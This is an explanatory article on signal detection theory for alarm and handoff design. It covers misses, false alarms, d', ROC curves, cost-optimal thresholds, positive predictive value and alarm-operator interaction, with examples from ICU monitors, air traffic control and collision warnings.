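# Misses and False Alarms in Human-Automation Systems: How Alarms and Handoffs Are Designed

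## What an alarm decides, and how its errors are counted

An alarm automatically monitors a process and interrupts a person when the evidence suggests danger. Hospitals, aircraft, cars and chemical plants depend on alarms, and software that stops to ask a person for a decision poses much the same design problem. Because the evidence is rarely clear, an alarm that catches nearly every danger will also sound when there is none. Requiring stronger evidence reduces these false alarms but causes the alarm to miss some real emergencies.

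A heart monitor beside an intensive-care bed, for example, records the electrocardiogram (ECG) through electrodes on the skin. Each heartbeat appears as a sharp spike, the QRS complex. When the software finds no QRS for several seconds, it sounds the alarm for asystole, which means the heart has stopped beating. A loose electrode can produce the same flat trace in a patient who is sitting up and talking. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, an observational study of intensive-care patients, therefore used other evidence to judge afterwards which alarms had been true. The study counted an asystole alarm as true if the pressure inside an artery fell to near zero at the same moment, or if the medical record documented a cardiac arrest at that time. It counted the alarm as false if the pressure held up, or if any of the seven ECG leads still showed a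 QRS.

The heart has either stopped or not, and the monitor either sounds or stays silent, which gives four outcomes.

| | Alarm sounds | Monitor stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Heart has stopped (signal) | Hit | Miss |
| Heart is beating (noise) | False alarm | Correct rejection |

The hit rate is the share of signal occasions on which the alarm sounds. The false-alarm rate is the share of noise occasions on which it sounds. The miss rate is one minus the hit rate, and the correct-rejection rate is one minus the false-alarm rate, so the first two rates determine all four. They don't determine the share of alarms that are false, which also depends on how often the signal, here a stopped heart, occurs.

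### Evidence, threshold and sensitivity

Signal detection theory, the standard account of such decisions, grew out of work on radar and radio reception. According to Acoustics Today (2021), Wesley Peterson and Ted Birdsall of the Electronic Defense Group at the University of Michigan wrote mathematical papers on ideal detectors in the 1950s. Their colleague Spike Tanner applied the ideas to human perception. David Green and John Swets developed them into a general theory of how people detect faint stimuli, and their 1966 book spread the theory through psychology.

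The theory reduces all the evidence on a given occasion to one number. Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* gives the example of a walker on a foggy night who combines a sound of footsteps, a faint outline and a trace of perfume into a single impression that somebody is there. For the asystole alarm, the number could be the time since the last QRS. The number varies between occasions even when the state of the world is the same, so noise produces one bell-shaped distribution of evidence and signals produce another, which overlaps the first but has a higher mean. The designer must choose a threshold, and the alarm sounds whenever the evidence exceeds it. The asystole alarm in the observational study required about five to six seconds without a QRS, while the one in *Performance and safety of a novel, cable-free, patch-based, and AI-enhanced ECG monitoring*, a comparison of two monitoring systems,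 required four. The shorter wait detects more stopped hearts, and detects them sooner, but it also causes more false alarms from gaps in the trace.

Sensitivity, written d' and pronounced "d prime", is the distance between the means of the two distributions in standard deviations:

d' = (mean of signal − mean of noise) / standard deviation

If both distributions are normal and equally wide, d' and the threshold fix every rate in the table of outcomes.

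| Threshold, in standard deviations above the noise mean | False-alarm rate | Hit rate if d' = 2 | Hit rate if d' = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.98 | above 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.84 |

With d' at 2, raising the threshold by two standard deviations cuts the false-alarm rate from 50% to 2% but raises the miss rate from 2% to 50%. Any change in threshold that lowers one rate raises the other. A detector with a d' of 3 does better at each of these thresholds because its evidence differs more between the two states.

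The threshold can also be written as a likelihood ratio, beta, which is how many times more probable evidence of exactly that strength is under signal than under noise. For a d' of 2, the three thresholds in the table correspond to betas of about 0.14, 1 and 7.4. The best beta depends on how often danger occurs and how serious each kind of error is.

Simple accuracy scores depend on both sensitivity and threshold. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science compares two people in a memory test, one with a hit rate of 0.84 and a false-alarm rate of 0.16, the other with 0.98 and 0.50. Averaged over old and new items, the first scores 84% correct and the second 74%. Yet both have the same sensitivity, a d' of 2, and differ only in how readily they answer "yes". A buyer who ranked two alarms by percentage correct could likewise mistake a difference in threshold for a difference in sensitivity.

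To estimate d' from records, an analyst converts the hit rate and the false-alarm rate into positions on the standard normal curve (z-scores) and subtracts: d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate). In Landy's example, a detector scores 47 hits in 60 signal trials and 21 false alarms in 60 noise trials. The rates are 0.783 and 0.35, the z-scores are 0.784 and −0.385, and d' is 1.17. If a record contains no misses or no false alarms, the formula gives no finite value because a z-score is infinite. A common correction adds half a trial to each of the four counts (hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections), which lowers d' to 1.15 in this example. Alarms for rare dangers often need this correction, because their records may contain only a handful of real events and no misses.

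Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC curve. It runs from the lower left corner, where the alarm never sounds, to the upper right, where it always does. For a detector with no information, the curve is the diagonal between these corners, and a larger d' bends it towards the upper left. Changing the threshold moves the alarm along its curve, but reaching a higher curve requires better evidence. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen signal yields stronger evidence than a randomly chosen piece of noise, from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation. Analysts often prefer the area to d' because real signal and noise distributions are seldom equally wide, and when their widths differ, no single d' describes the whole curve.

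A 2015 competition on heart alarms showed that longer recordings can help programs tell true alarms from false ones. The PhysioNet/Computing in Cardiology Challenge used 1,250 alarms for life-threatening rhythms, each labelled true or false by experts, according to *Reduction of false alarms in the intensive care unit*. Winning programs suppressed 88% of the false alarms but also 8% of the true ones, as *Machine Learning and Decision Support in Critical Care* reports. With 30 more seconds of recording, the figures were 80% and 1%. It is hard to tell from these percentages how much the extra time helped, because fewer true alarms were suppressed but more false ones got through. If each alarm that a program lets through counts as a "yes", however, the formula above gives a d' of about 2.6 for the shorter recordings and 3.2 for the longer ones. The extra 30 seconds is still a long delay for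 a patient whose heart has stopped. Programs can also get better evidence by combining more channels. *Role of a Deep‐Learning Based Convolutional Neural Network Model* (Khanolkar, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network that classifies alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast rhythm, from several raw waveforms. The competition could not test programs on emergencies that bedside monitors had missed, because every recording came from an occasion when a monitor had already alarmed.

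### The person at the other end

A heart monitor continuously tracks a patient's heart and alerts a nurse, who checks the patient and decides what to do. Most alarms in medicine, transport and industry follow this pattern. It involves two detectors, because the nurse also judges whether there is a problem, using her own evidence and threshold. The pair's performance can therefore differ from that of the monitor alone.

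A handoff is an alarm that also transfers the task to a person. For example, a car steering itself along a motorway may reach roadworks that its software cannot handle and alert the driver to take the wheel. The signal is a situation that the automation cannot handle. Alerting the driver in such a situation is a hit, failing to do so is a miss, and alerting the driver when the software could have coped is a false alarm. A nurse who finds that an asystole alarm was false can walk away because the monitor is still tracking the patient, but a driver who takes over must do all the driving. The driver must also be ready within the time budget, which is the interval between the alert and the moment when the person must be in control. Much the same is true when an AI agent stops work and refers a decision to a reviewer.

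### Correct alarms that nobody needs

A false alarm sounds when the signal is absent. A nuisance alarm is technically correct but calls for no action. A higher threshold or better evidence reduces false alarms, but avoiding nuisance alarms requires information about what the person already knows or has done.

Radar software used in US air traffic control projects the paths of aircraft and displays a conflict alert when it predicts that two of them will soon come too close. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007), a report for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), compared 607 of these alerts with recordings of controllers' radio calls. Controllers did not respond to 62% of the alerts in en route centres, which handle aircraft between airports, or to 44% of those in terminal facilities. None of the unanswered alerts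 ended in an operational error, the FAA's term for a breach of the separation rules. When controllers did respond, they had done so before the alert in 67% of cases.

Many of the reasons were mundane: a controller had already ordered a turn that the radar had not yet registered; the pilots were keeping apart by sight, which the software could not detect; or military aircraft were flying close together by prior agreement. Allendoerfer and colleagues call all such alerts nuisances, including those where no breach would have occurred, which are false alarms in signal detection terms. Controllers use "false alert" only for an alert set off by a phantom radar target.

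The FAA report estimates from these figures that 81% to 87% of conflict alerts were nuisances or unnecessary. That estimate is probably high. It counts an alert as useless if the controller had already acted, although a second warning can confirm that a problem is unresolved. It also relies on silence as evidence, but a controller who looked at the screen, judged the situation safe and said nothing would have left no trace on the recordings. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) later gave lower estimates of unnecessary alerts, 62% and 44%. Even these suggest that about half of the alerts had no visible result.

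A deeper problem is that a projected collision, unlike a stopped heart, is partly a guess about the future. A conflict is present if the aircraft would lose separation *unless somebody acts*. Once a controller has turned one of them away, nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise, so the alert can't be classified with certainty as a hit or a false alarm.

An alert can also come too early or too late. Allendoerfer and colleagues describe two aircraft approaching the same point from opposite directions, where one pilot intends to turn in 12 seconds. The software has no access to that intention, so it displays an alert for a conflict that the turn will resolve. They call this a "false alert but early". A "hit but late" is a correct alert that comes too late to prevent the loss of separation. A longer look-ahead time produces fewer late hits but more early false alerts, so the designer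 again has to trade one kind of error for another.

Controllers' responses to alerts are also more complicated than a yes or no. In the 23 cases where a controller's first response to an aircraft was an instruction after the alert, the median delay was 88 seconds. Many evidently kept watching until the situation was clearer. For this reason, Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai (2008), in *The Complexity of Signal Detection*, consider that traditional signal detection theory does not fully describe real decisions in air traffic control.

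### Signals that come in degrees

The FAA usually requires aircraft in low-altitude cruise to stay at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically, and this rule classes every pair of aircraft as either in conflict or not. Controllers, however, judge conflict by degree. Two aircraft 8 miles apart may need urgent attention in a sector full of climbing and descending traffic, while two in level cruise may close to 6 miles without causing concern. *Fuzzy Signal Detection Theory* (Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock, 2000) uses this example to argue that events should be classed as "signal" or "noise" by degree.

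Their method borrows from fuzzy logic, in which an item can belong partly to a set. Each event receives a value *s* between 0 and 1 for how far it is a signal, and each response a value *r* for how far it amounts to a "yes". In their air traffic illustration a collision has an *s* of 1, a separation of 5 miles 0.90, one of 7.4 miles 0.80, one of 10 miles 0.50, and anything beyond about 20 miles practically zero. Four formulas then divide the event among the outcomes:

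- hit = the smaller of *s* and *r*
- miss = *s* − *r*, or zero if that is negative
- false alarm = *r* − *s*, or zero if that is negative
- correct rejection = the smaller of 1 − *s* and 1 − *r*

When two aircraft are 7.4 miles apart, *s* is 0.8. If a conflict detector responds with a strength of 0.9, the event counts as 0.8 of a hit, 0.1 of a false alarm and 0.1 of a correct rejection, with no miss. An ordinary alarm can only sound or stay silent. If it sounds, the event counts as 0.8 of a hit and 0.2 of a false alarm. If it stays silent, the event counts as 0.8 of a miss and 0.2 of a correct rejection. Under the five-mile rule, the same alert would count entirely as a false alarm.

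The rest of the analysis is the same as before. The hit rate is the sum of the partial hits divided by the sum of the *s* values, and the false-alarm rate is the sum of the partial false alarms divided by the sum of the 1 − *s* values. For a sample of 19 events, Parasuraman and colleagues obtain a hit rate of 0.773, a false-alarm rate of 0.236, and a d' of 1.47. If every *s* and *r* is exactly 0 or 1, the formulas produce the ordinary table.

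Someone has to choose the curve that turns miles into degrees of signal, and a different curve would give different error rates. Parasuraman and colleagues concede that such choices are partly subjective, but reply that a sharp cutoff is often arbitrary too. That is fair, though a legal cutoff is at least the same for everyone. A more practical problem is that the method penalizes yes-or-no alarms for ambiguous events. When *s* is 0.6, the best such an alarm can do is sound, and the method still counts 0.4 of a false alarm. A yes-or-no alarm that faces many ambiguous events will therefore look worse than one that faces clear ones, and its scores aren't comparable with those of a system that can respond by degrees.

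Partial membership handles near misses well, whereas a sharp rule counts them as errors. It helps less with alerts about conflicts that a controller is already resolving, because the distance between the aircraft is the same whether or not the controller has noticed the conflict. Parasuraman and colleagues allow the curve to depend on context and time, so a designer could lower *s* once a turn is under way. The software would need to receive that information, however, and Allendoerfer and colleagues found that controllers who rely on visual separation may record this only on a paper strip, or not at all.

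## The threshold that minimises expected cost

A designer who can quantify how often danger occurs and how much harm each error does can calculate the best threshold with a few lines of algebra, which Landy sets out in full. In this derivation, each event is again either wholly signal or wholly noise, and all four outcomes are measured on one scale, such as money or minutes of work.

### From costs to a threshold

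Let p be the base rate, the share of occasions on which danger is present. A hit has the value V_H and a correct rejection the value V_CR, while a miss costs C_M and a false alarm C_FA. Once some evidence x has arrived, the two possible responses have these expected values:

- alarm: P(danger given x) × V_H − P(no danger given x) × C_FA
- stay silent: P(no danger given x) × V_CR − P(danger given x) × C_M

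Alarming is better when the first line is larger. Collecting the terms gives a condition on the odds of danger:

P(danger given x) / P(no danger given x) > (V_CR + C_FA) / (V_H + C_M)

The top of the right-hand fraction is the price of alarming on a safe occasion: the cost of the false alarm plus the value of the correct rejection that silence would have earned. The bottom is the price of silence on a dangerous one. By Bayes' rule, the odds of danger after the evidence equal the odds before it, p/(1 − p), multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Dividing both sides by the prior odds leaves the likelihood ratio alone on the left, and on the right the best value of beta:

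beta* = [(1 − p)/p] × [(V_CR + C_FA)/(V_H + C_M)]

The alarm should sound whenever the likelihood ratio exceeds beta*. The first factor is large when the danger is rare, which raises the threshold, and the second is small when a miss is much worse than a false alarm, which lowers it. Landy points out that airport baggage screeners face both conditions at once. Very few bags contain a bomb, which favours a high threshold, but a missed bomb could bring down an aircraft, while a false alarm means a second search and an annoyed passenger. Radiologists reading mammograms are in the same position.

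In *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) apply the formula to people who check AI-written drafts for errors. They warn that a test which scores only the errors caught rewards suspicion. By the formula, if false alarms carry no penalty and correct rejections earn no credit, beta* is zero and the best strategy is to mark every sentence as wrong.

Many modern detectors produce a probability of danger instead of a likelihood ratio. The probability already includes the base rate, so the rule becomes simpler. With both V terms set to zero, silence has an expected cost of P × C_M and an alarm one of (1 − P) × C_FA, where P is the probability of danger. As *Optimal Stopping in Sequential Clinical Prediction* (2026) proves in a few lines, the alarm is cheaper when

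P > C_FA / (C_FA + C_M)

If the two errors cost the same, the alarm should sound when the probability of the event is above 50%. If a miss costs four times as much as a false alarm, the threshold should be 20%, and if it costs 99 times as much, 1%. Setting the V terms to zero doesn't change the threshold as long as the designer measures the cost of a miss relative to a hit and the cost of a false alarm relative to a correct rejection. Even after a hit, somebody usually has to treat the patient or stop the machine, so C_M should cover only the extra harm of not having been warned.

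In *From Confidence Scores to Decision Consequences*, Bench (2026) calculated such thresholds for software that looks for atrial fibrillation in the pulse signal from a wearable sensor. This irregular heart rhythm can cause strokes, so the cost of a miss depends on how likely an untreated patient is to have one. The best threshold is a probability of 0.381 at a yearly stroke risk of 2.5%, 0.293 at 3.7%, and 0.218 at 5.5%. Under the rule, these thresholds imply that a miss costs about 1.6, 2.4 and 3.6 times as much as a false alarm, respectively.

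*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) applies the same threshold, instead of the customary 0.5, to computer security alerts about possible attacks. It also sends an analyst some alerts slightly below the threshold if the model is very uncertain about them. If the probabilities were accurate and the costs were right, this exception could only raise the expected cost. It makes sense as a precaution when the analyst can't fully trust the probabilities.

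### A worked example

Suppose a detector with a d' of 2 judges 10,000 occasions, and danger is present on 100 of them, so p is 1%. A miss costs as much as 500 false alarms, and correct outcomes have no cost or value. Then

beta* = 99 × (1/500) ≈ 0.20

The alarm should sound even when the evidence is up to five times more probable on a safe occasion than on a dangerous one. To find where this lies on the scale of evidence, measured in standard deviations above the noise mean, Landy gives the conversion

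threshold = d'/2 + ln(beta)/d'

which yields 1 − 0.81, or 0.19. Because the logarithm turns the two factors of beta* into a sum, their effects can be separated. The rarity of danger raises the threshold by 2.30 standard deviations from the neutral point of 1.0, and the high cost of a miss lowers it by 3.11.

Some other thresholds are included for comparison in the table below. The last column takes the cost of one false alarm as its unit.

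| Threshold | Hits (of 100) | False alarms (of 9,900) | Share of alarms that are true | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always alarm | 100 | 9,900 | 1.0% | 9,900 |
| 0.19 | 96 | 4,203 | 2.2% | 5,960 |
| 0.5 | 93 | 3,055 | 3.0% | 6,390 |
| 1.0 | 84 | 1,571 | 5.1% | 9,500 |
| 2.0 | 50 | 225 | 18% | 25,200 |
| Never alarm | 0 | 0 | – | 50,000 |

At the best threshold, the detector catches 96% of dangers and alarms on 42% of safe occasions. Raising the threshold to 1.0 reduces false alarms to 16% of safe occasions, but the expected cost is then almost as high as that of alarming every time, because the 12 extra misses outweigh the more than 2,600 false alarms avoided. A threshold of 1.0 would be the right choice if a miss were as bad as 99 false alarms.

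The cost curve is fairly flat near its lowest point. Raising the threshold from 0.19 to 0.5 removes more than a quarter of the false alarms and increases the total cost by only 7%. If the calculation leaves out a reason to avoid false alarms, a designer can therefore raise the threshold somewhat above the calculated optimum without adding much to the total cost.

### Why most alarms for rare dangers are false

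The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alarms that are true. The negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of silences during which nothing is wrong. With H for the hit rate and F for the false-alarm rate,

PPV = pH / [pH + (1 − p)F]

NPV = (1 − p)(1 − F) / [(1 − p)(1 − F) + p(1 − H)]

In the example, the best threshold gives a PPV of about 2% and an NPV of 99.94%. Hit rates and false-alarm rates are useful to the designer, who can check the record to see which occasions were dangerous. A nurse or driver has only the alarm and needs to know how likely it is to be true. Some authors use "false-alarm rate" to mean the share of *alarms* that are false, which is one minus the PPV. In the example, about 98% of alarms are false, while 42% of safe occasions set off an alarm.

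PPV is low because safe occasions far outnumber dangerous ones. Before any evidence, the odds of danger in the example are 1 to 99. An alarm multiplies those odds by H/F, which is about 2.3 at the best threshold and 5.3 at a threshold of 1.0. For half of the alarms to be true, H/F would have to be 99. A detector with a d' of 2 reaches that ratio only at a threshold of about 2.9, where it misses 82% of the dangers. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) point out that even very sensitive detectors with very strict thresholds often have a low PPV because dangerous conditions are usually so improbable.

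NPV, by contrast, can be high for a rare danger even if the detector doesn't work. In the example, nothing is wrong on 99% of occasions, so an alarm that never sounded would have an NPV of 99%.

Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, examined this problem in devices that warn drivers of an impending crash. Engineers by then had cheap and reliable radar, low-noise sensors, and accurate algorithms for particular kinds of crash, such as running into the car in front, so a warning system could have both a high hit rate and a low false-alarm rate. They argued that such a system could still be ineffective, because collisions are so rare that the probability of one, given an alarm, can remain quite low.

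Some invented numbers show the size of the effect. Suppose a collision threatens on one in 100,000 of the occasions that a system judges, and the system warns on 99.9% of those occasions and 0.1% of the rest. With a d' above 6, it would be an excellent detector, but it would still produce about a hundred false alarms for every true one.

Real figures from early systems were worse. Smith and Zhang (2004), in *SAfety VEhicles using adaptive Interface Technology (Task 9)*, a literature review for a US government programme, cite an estimate that a driver has a rear-end collision about once in 25 years. In a field test of forward-collision warnings, the first fifteen drivers received about 1.5 alerts an hour. At that rate, someone who drove for an hour a day would receive nearly 14,000 alerts in 25 years. Smith and Zhang note that near misses also deserve an alert, which narrows the gap, but they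 still expected unnecessary alerts to outnumber appropriate ones by several orders of magnitude.

Counting near misses as signals raises the base rate, which changes the PPV even though the radar stays the same. The designer's definition of danger can affect PPV as much as the sensor's quality does, and two published PPVs are comparable only if they are based on the same definition.

In a 1997 review of how people use and misuse automation, Parasuraman and Riley attribute many troublesome false alarms to designers who ignore the base rate when they trade misses against false alarms. No doubt many designers do, but in the worked example 98% of alarms are false even though the threshold calculation fully accounts for the base rate. A low PPV can result from a badly chosen threshold, or from a well-chosen one when a mediocre detector has to catch rare and terrible events. The two cases call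 for different remedies, and the PPV alone isn't enough to distinguish them.

The weakest alarms are also less likely to be true than the average one. In the example, an alarm that only just crosses the threshold has a 1/501 (0.2%) probability of being true, a fifth of the 1% base rate. The evidence behind it is mildly reassuring, but the alarm sounds anyway because a miss is so much worse than a false alarm. Someone who investigates such an alarm and finds no sign of a problem may reasonably conclude that the device is broken, even though it is working as the formula requires.

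### When a miss is almost beyond price

With the same detector and base rate, each tenfold increase in the ratio of the cost of a miss to the cost of a false alarm lowers the threshold by 1.15 standard deviations. A designer who believes that no number of false alarms could be as bad as a death may enter a very large cost for a miss, which makes the threshold very low.

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Best threshold | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
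|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.34 | 74% | 9% |
| 500 | 0.19 | 96% | 42% |
| 5,000 | −0.96 | 99.8% | 83% |
| 50,000 | −2.11 | above 99.9% | 98% |

By the last row, the alarm sounds on nearly every occasion and so carries almost no information. A hospital that truly considered a missed cardiac arrest as bad as 50,000 false alarms would need a nurse at every bedside rather than a better-tuned monitor, because it would in effect be treating every occasion as dangerous. If it can't afford that, then either it doesn't in practice consider a miss that bad, or it has understated the burden of a false alarm.

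*Removable Defects* (2026), an economic analysis of systems that must either act or refer a task upwards, accepts the first part of this. It calls the threshold "an economic quantity, not an engineering constant" and concludes that, as stakes rise, the same detector should move along its ROC curve towards alarming more. On this view, a system is badly built if nobody can adjust its threshold when the stakes change. The analysis also proposes gathering better evidence as an alternative to changing the threshold. Under a standard result on hypothesis testing, the evidence needed grows only with the logarithm of one over the miss rate, so each tenfold reduction in the miss rate takes the same extra amount of evidence.

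In the worked example, averaging four independent readings of the same quality would double d' from 2 to 4. With a miss still costing as much as 500 false alarms, the best threshold would then catch 99% of dangers and alarm on less than 6% of safe occasions. PPV would rise from 2% to 15%, and the total cost would fall from 5,960 to about 950. Adjusting the threshold alone cannot produce a comparable improvement. But the readings must be independent, and often they aren't. A loose electrode, for example, gives the same flat trace on all four readings.

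### What the formula takes for granted

Everything so far assumes that the costs of the errors are known. The atrial fibrillation thresholds are sensitive to one input, falling from 0.381 to 0.218 as the assumed yearly risk of stroke rises from 2.5% to 5.5%. A clinic might well screen patients across that range together. Bench counts only money, over a single year, and describes its cost model as a toy. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026), a study of whether to offer a donated kidney in the usual sequence or outside it, fixes seven cost ratios in advance, from 0.1 to 9, instead of choosing one. Under the probability rule, those ratios correspond to thresholds from 91% down to 10%.

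A rough estimate of the cost ratio is enough, provided that it has the right order of magnitude. If the designer in the worked example assumes a ratio of 500 and the true ratio is 250 or 1,000, the total cost is about 8% above the minimum. If the true ratio is 50 or 5,000, the total cost is at least double the minimum. For many alarms, even a rough estimate is hard to make. The cost of a missed cardiac arrest is at least recognisable, but nobody records how much one more false alarm disrupts a nurse's concentration or a patient's sleep. The costs also fall on different people. A manufacturer may face a lawsuit over a miss, while its customers bear the false alarms, so a threshold that is optimal for one need not be optimal for the other.

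The formula also assumes that each error adds its own amount to the total cost, regardless of the circumstances. Yet a false alarm that draws the only nurse on duty away from a real emergency does far more harm than one on a quiet night. The formula treats each decision as separate, but a monitor that stays silent now can still alarm in ten seconds. What it counts as a miss may therefore be only a delay, and waiting has value because more evidence will arrive. *Bayesian sequential decision-making for adaptive early warning of bridge failure risk* (2026) addresses this by choosing a warning threshold that accounts for future as well as present costs. The best threshold differs between sensors on the same bridge, so a single threshold may not suit a whole installation.

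The base rate must also hold steady. Suppose the detector in the example moves to a place where danger is present on 0.1% of occasions instead of 1%, as might happen if a hospital extends intensive-care monitoring to ordinary wards. The best threshold rises from 0.19 to 1.35. If the threshold stays at 0.19, the expected cost is about twice the minimum, and only 0.2% of alarms are true. Even at the new threshold, PPV is just 0.8%, lower than before the move, because no threshold can fully compensate for danger being ten times rarer.

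The meaning of the evidence can change even when the base rate stays the same. Bench tested this by adding random noise to the pulse recordings, as a poor sensor might. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, false alarms rose from 409 to 3,746 among the same 15,377 recordings. The hit rate also rose, from 40% to 51%, but mostly because the noise led the model to report atrial fibrillation more often in people with and without the condition.

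A detector that reports probabilities needs them to be calibrated, meaning that danger is present in about 30% of the cases to which it gives a probability of 30%. *Sample Complexity and Decision-Theoretic Guarantees for Bayesian Model Averaging over Decision Trees* (2026) gives an example from medical screening. A miss costs twice as much as a false alarm, so the threshold is one third. Patients in one group have a 40% chance of disease, so the alarm should sound. An overconfident model, which pushes every probability too far towards 0 or 1, gives them 23%, and the alarm stays silent even though the threshold is correct.

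The least safe assumption is probably that a false alarm costs the same however many came before it. Nadler, Young and Fisher, in *Evaluation of Two Stage Crash Warning System on Inner City Busses*, start from this assumption and then take it apart. They imagine a bus that meets ten real pedestrian threats in every 100 miles. A strike costs $2 million, and its probability is 0.1% after a true warning, 10% after a miss and 1% after a false alarm. They compare three settings of the warning:

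| Misses per 100 miles | False alarms per 100 miles | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | $456,000 |
| 1 | 3 | $278,000 |
| 0.1 | 20 | $439,800 |

The inputs are illustrative, and the losses are larger than any bus company could survive, but the setting with the lowest expected cost is in the middle, as is usual. Nadler and colleagues expect the three strike probabilities to vary with the setting, which makes the best threshold harder to find. Drivers who rarely hear a false alarm may come to trust the warning and look less carefully, so that each miss becomes more dangerous. Frequent false alarms can reduce that trust and make drivers slower to act on a true alarm.

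A small change in behaviour would reverse the result of the worked example. Suppose people act on every true alarm when the threshold is 1.0, but the extra false alarms at 0.19 lead them to ignore some of the true ones, each with the full cost of a miss. If they ignore more than about 7% of true alarms, the threshold of 0.19, which the formula gives as optimal, has the higher expected cost. The formula would still be correct for a machine that acted on its own alarms. When a person responds to the alarms, C_FA has to include the effect of each false alarm on the response to the next true one, and we can measure that effect only by observing real operators.

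### Capping the false-alarm rate instead

Designers who can't agree on costs can instead fix the highest false-alarm rate they will accept and choose the detector that catches the most dangers within that limit. The statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson showed in 1933 that the best such detector for a given body of evidence also compares the likelihood ratio with a threshold. The Neyman-Pearson rule therefore gives the same ROC curve as the cost formula and differs only in how the designer picks a point on it.

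Capping the false-alarm rate is attractive because it requires neither a cost nor a base rate. To set a cap of 5%, the designer needs only enough safe occasions to find the level of evidence that 5% of them exceed. Safe occasions are plentiful, but records of real disasters are scarce, which still limits what the designer can learn about the hit rate.

However, choosing a cap still sets the trade-off between misses and false alarms, as the cost ratio did before. The last column of the table below shows the cost ratio at which each cap would be optimal for the detector in the worked example.

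| Cap on false alarms | Threshold | Hit rate | PPV | Implied cost of a miss, in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.28 | 76% | 7% | 56 |
| 5% | 1.64 | 64% | 11% | 27 |
| 1% | 2.33 | 37% | 27% | 7 |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 14% | 58% | 1.5 |

A committee that caps the false-alarm rate at 1% because it sounds prudent implicitly treats a miss as only seven times as bad as a false alarm, and accepts a detector that misses nearly two thirds of the dangers. Few people would accept that ratio for a cardiac arrest if asked directly. The implied ratio also changes with the base rate. If danger becomes ten times rarer, the same 5% cap implies that a miss is about 275 times as bad as a false alarm, and PPV falls from 11% to just over 1%. Capping the false-alarm rate therefore does not guarantee that people will believe the alarms.

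The rule also does not determine what counts as an occasion. If a detector with a 5% cap judges a healthy patient once a minute, and each judgement is independent of the last, it will produce 72 false alarms a day. If it judges once a second, it will produce 4,320. Some industries instead limit false alarms per hour or per shift, which is closer to what the person on duty experiences, but somebody still has to decide how many missed dangers to accept in exchange for fewer false alarms.

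## The alarm and the operator as one detector

The thresholds calculated so far suit an alarm that acts on its own, but most alarms only prompt a person to look. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, therefore modelled the alarm and the operator as a single signal detection system, with automated factories, airliner cockpits and power-plant control rooms in mind. Their argument can be set out in steps:

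1. The alarm and the operator each receive noisy evidence about the same process, and their evidence is partly correlated.
2. The alarm responds first, with a yes or a no that depends on its threshold.
3. An alerted operator may examine the data, confirm or reject the alarm, and act.
4. How closely the operator looks depends on the alarm's behaviour and on the operator's other work.
5. The alarm's threshold therefore affects the outcome twice, through the alarm's own errors and through the operator's monitoring.

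A threshold chosen only to give the alarm good hit and false-alarm rates will therefore not give the best performance for the alarm and operator together. Sorkin and Woods describe this way of choosing thresholds as the usual practice, and they concluded that designers could gain a great deal by setting the alarm to suit the operator's workload.

The detector from the earlier example shows how much workload can matter. It has a d' of 2 and classifies 10,000 occasions, 100 of them dangerous. Suppose a nurse has time to check 1,000 alarms, picks them at random, and judges each one correctly.

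| Alarm threshold | Alarms | Share the nurse can check | Dangers found (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.19 | 4,300 | 23% | 22 |
| 1.0 | 1,655 | 60% | 51 |
| 1.32 | 1,000 | 100% | 75 |
| 2.0 | 275 | 100% | 50 |

The threshold of 0.19, which had the lowest expected cost when the alarm acted alone, is by far the worst of the four. The best threshold produces just as many alarms as the nurse can handle.

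Wickens and Colcombe report in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* that Sorkin and Woods also showed that the alarm and operator together may outperform the operator alone only when the alarm's false-alarm rate is fairly low. An operator with unlimited attention and perfect judgement could ignore a bad alarm and lose nothing, so the harm must come from the time that alarms take up or from operators giving them the wrong weight.

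### How an ideal operator would use the alarm

The operator has a threshold too. Without an alarm, its best value is beta*, which the cost formula gives. An alarm multiplies the odds of danger by H/F, its hit rate over its false-alarm rate. Because beta* is proportional to the odds *against* danger, the operator should multiply it by the inverse. The same reasoning applies to silence, which multiplies the odds of danger by (1 − H)/(1 − F). So

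beta after an alarm = beta* × F/H

beta after silence = beta* × (1 − F)/(1 − H)

Robinson and Sorkin described this strategy in 1985. Researchers call it the contingent criterion or contingent cutoff model because the operator uses two thresholds and the alarm's state determines which one applies.

For an alarm with an H of 0.84 and an F of 0.16, the two multipliers are 0.19 and 5.25. If beta* is 1, an operator who hears the alarm should act unless the other evidence is more than about five times as probable on a safe occasion as on a dangerous one. When the alarm is silent, the operator should act only if the evidence favours danger by more than about five to one. An operator with a d' of 2 would move the threshold from 1.0 to 0.17 after an alarm and to 1.83 after silence. The pair would have a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, compared with 84% and 16% for either alone. Its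 d' would be about 2.6.

Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, point out that the ratio between the two betas depends only on the alarm. The operator's skill and the costs of errors make no difference to it. They also give an approximation for the highest sensitivity that a pair can reach:

combined d' ≈ √(d'_operator² + d'_alarm² − 0.3 × d'_operator × d'_alarm)

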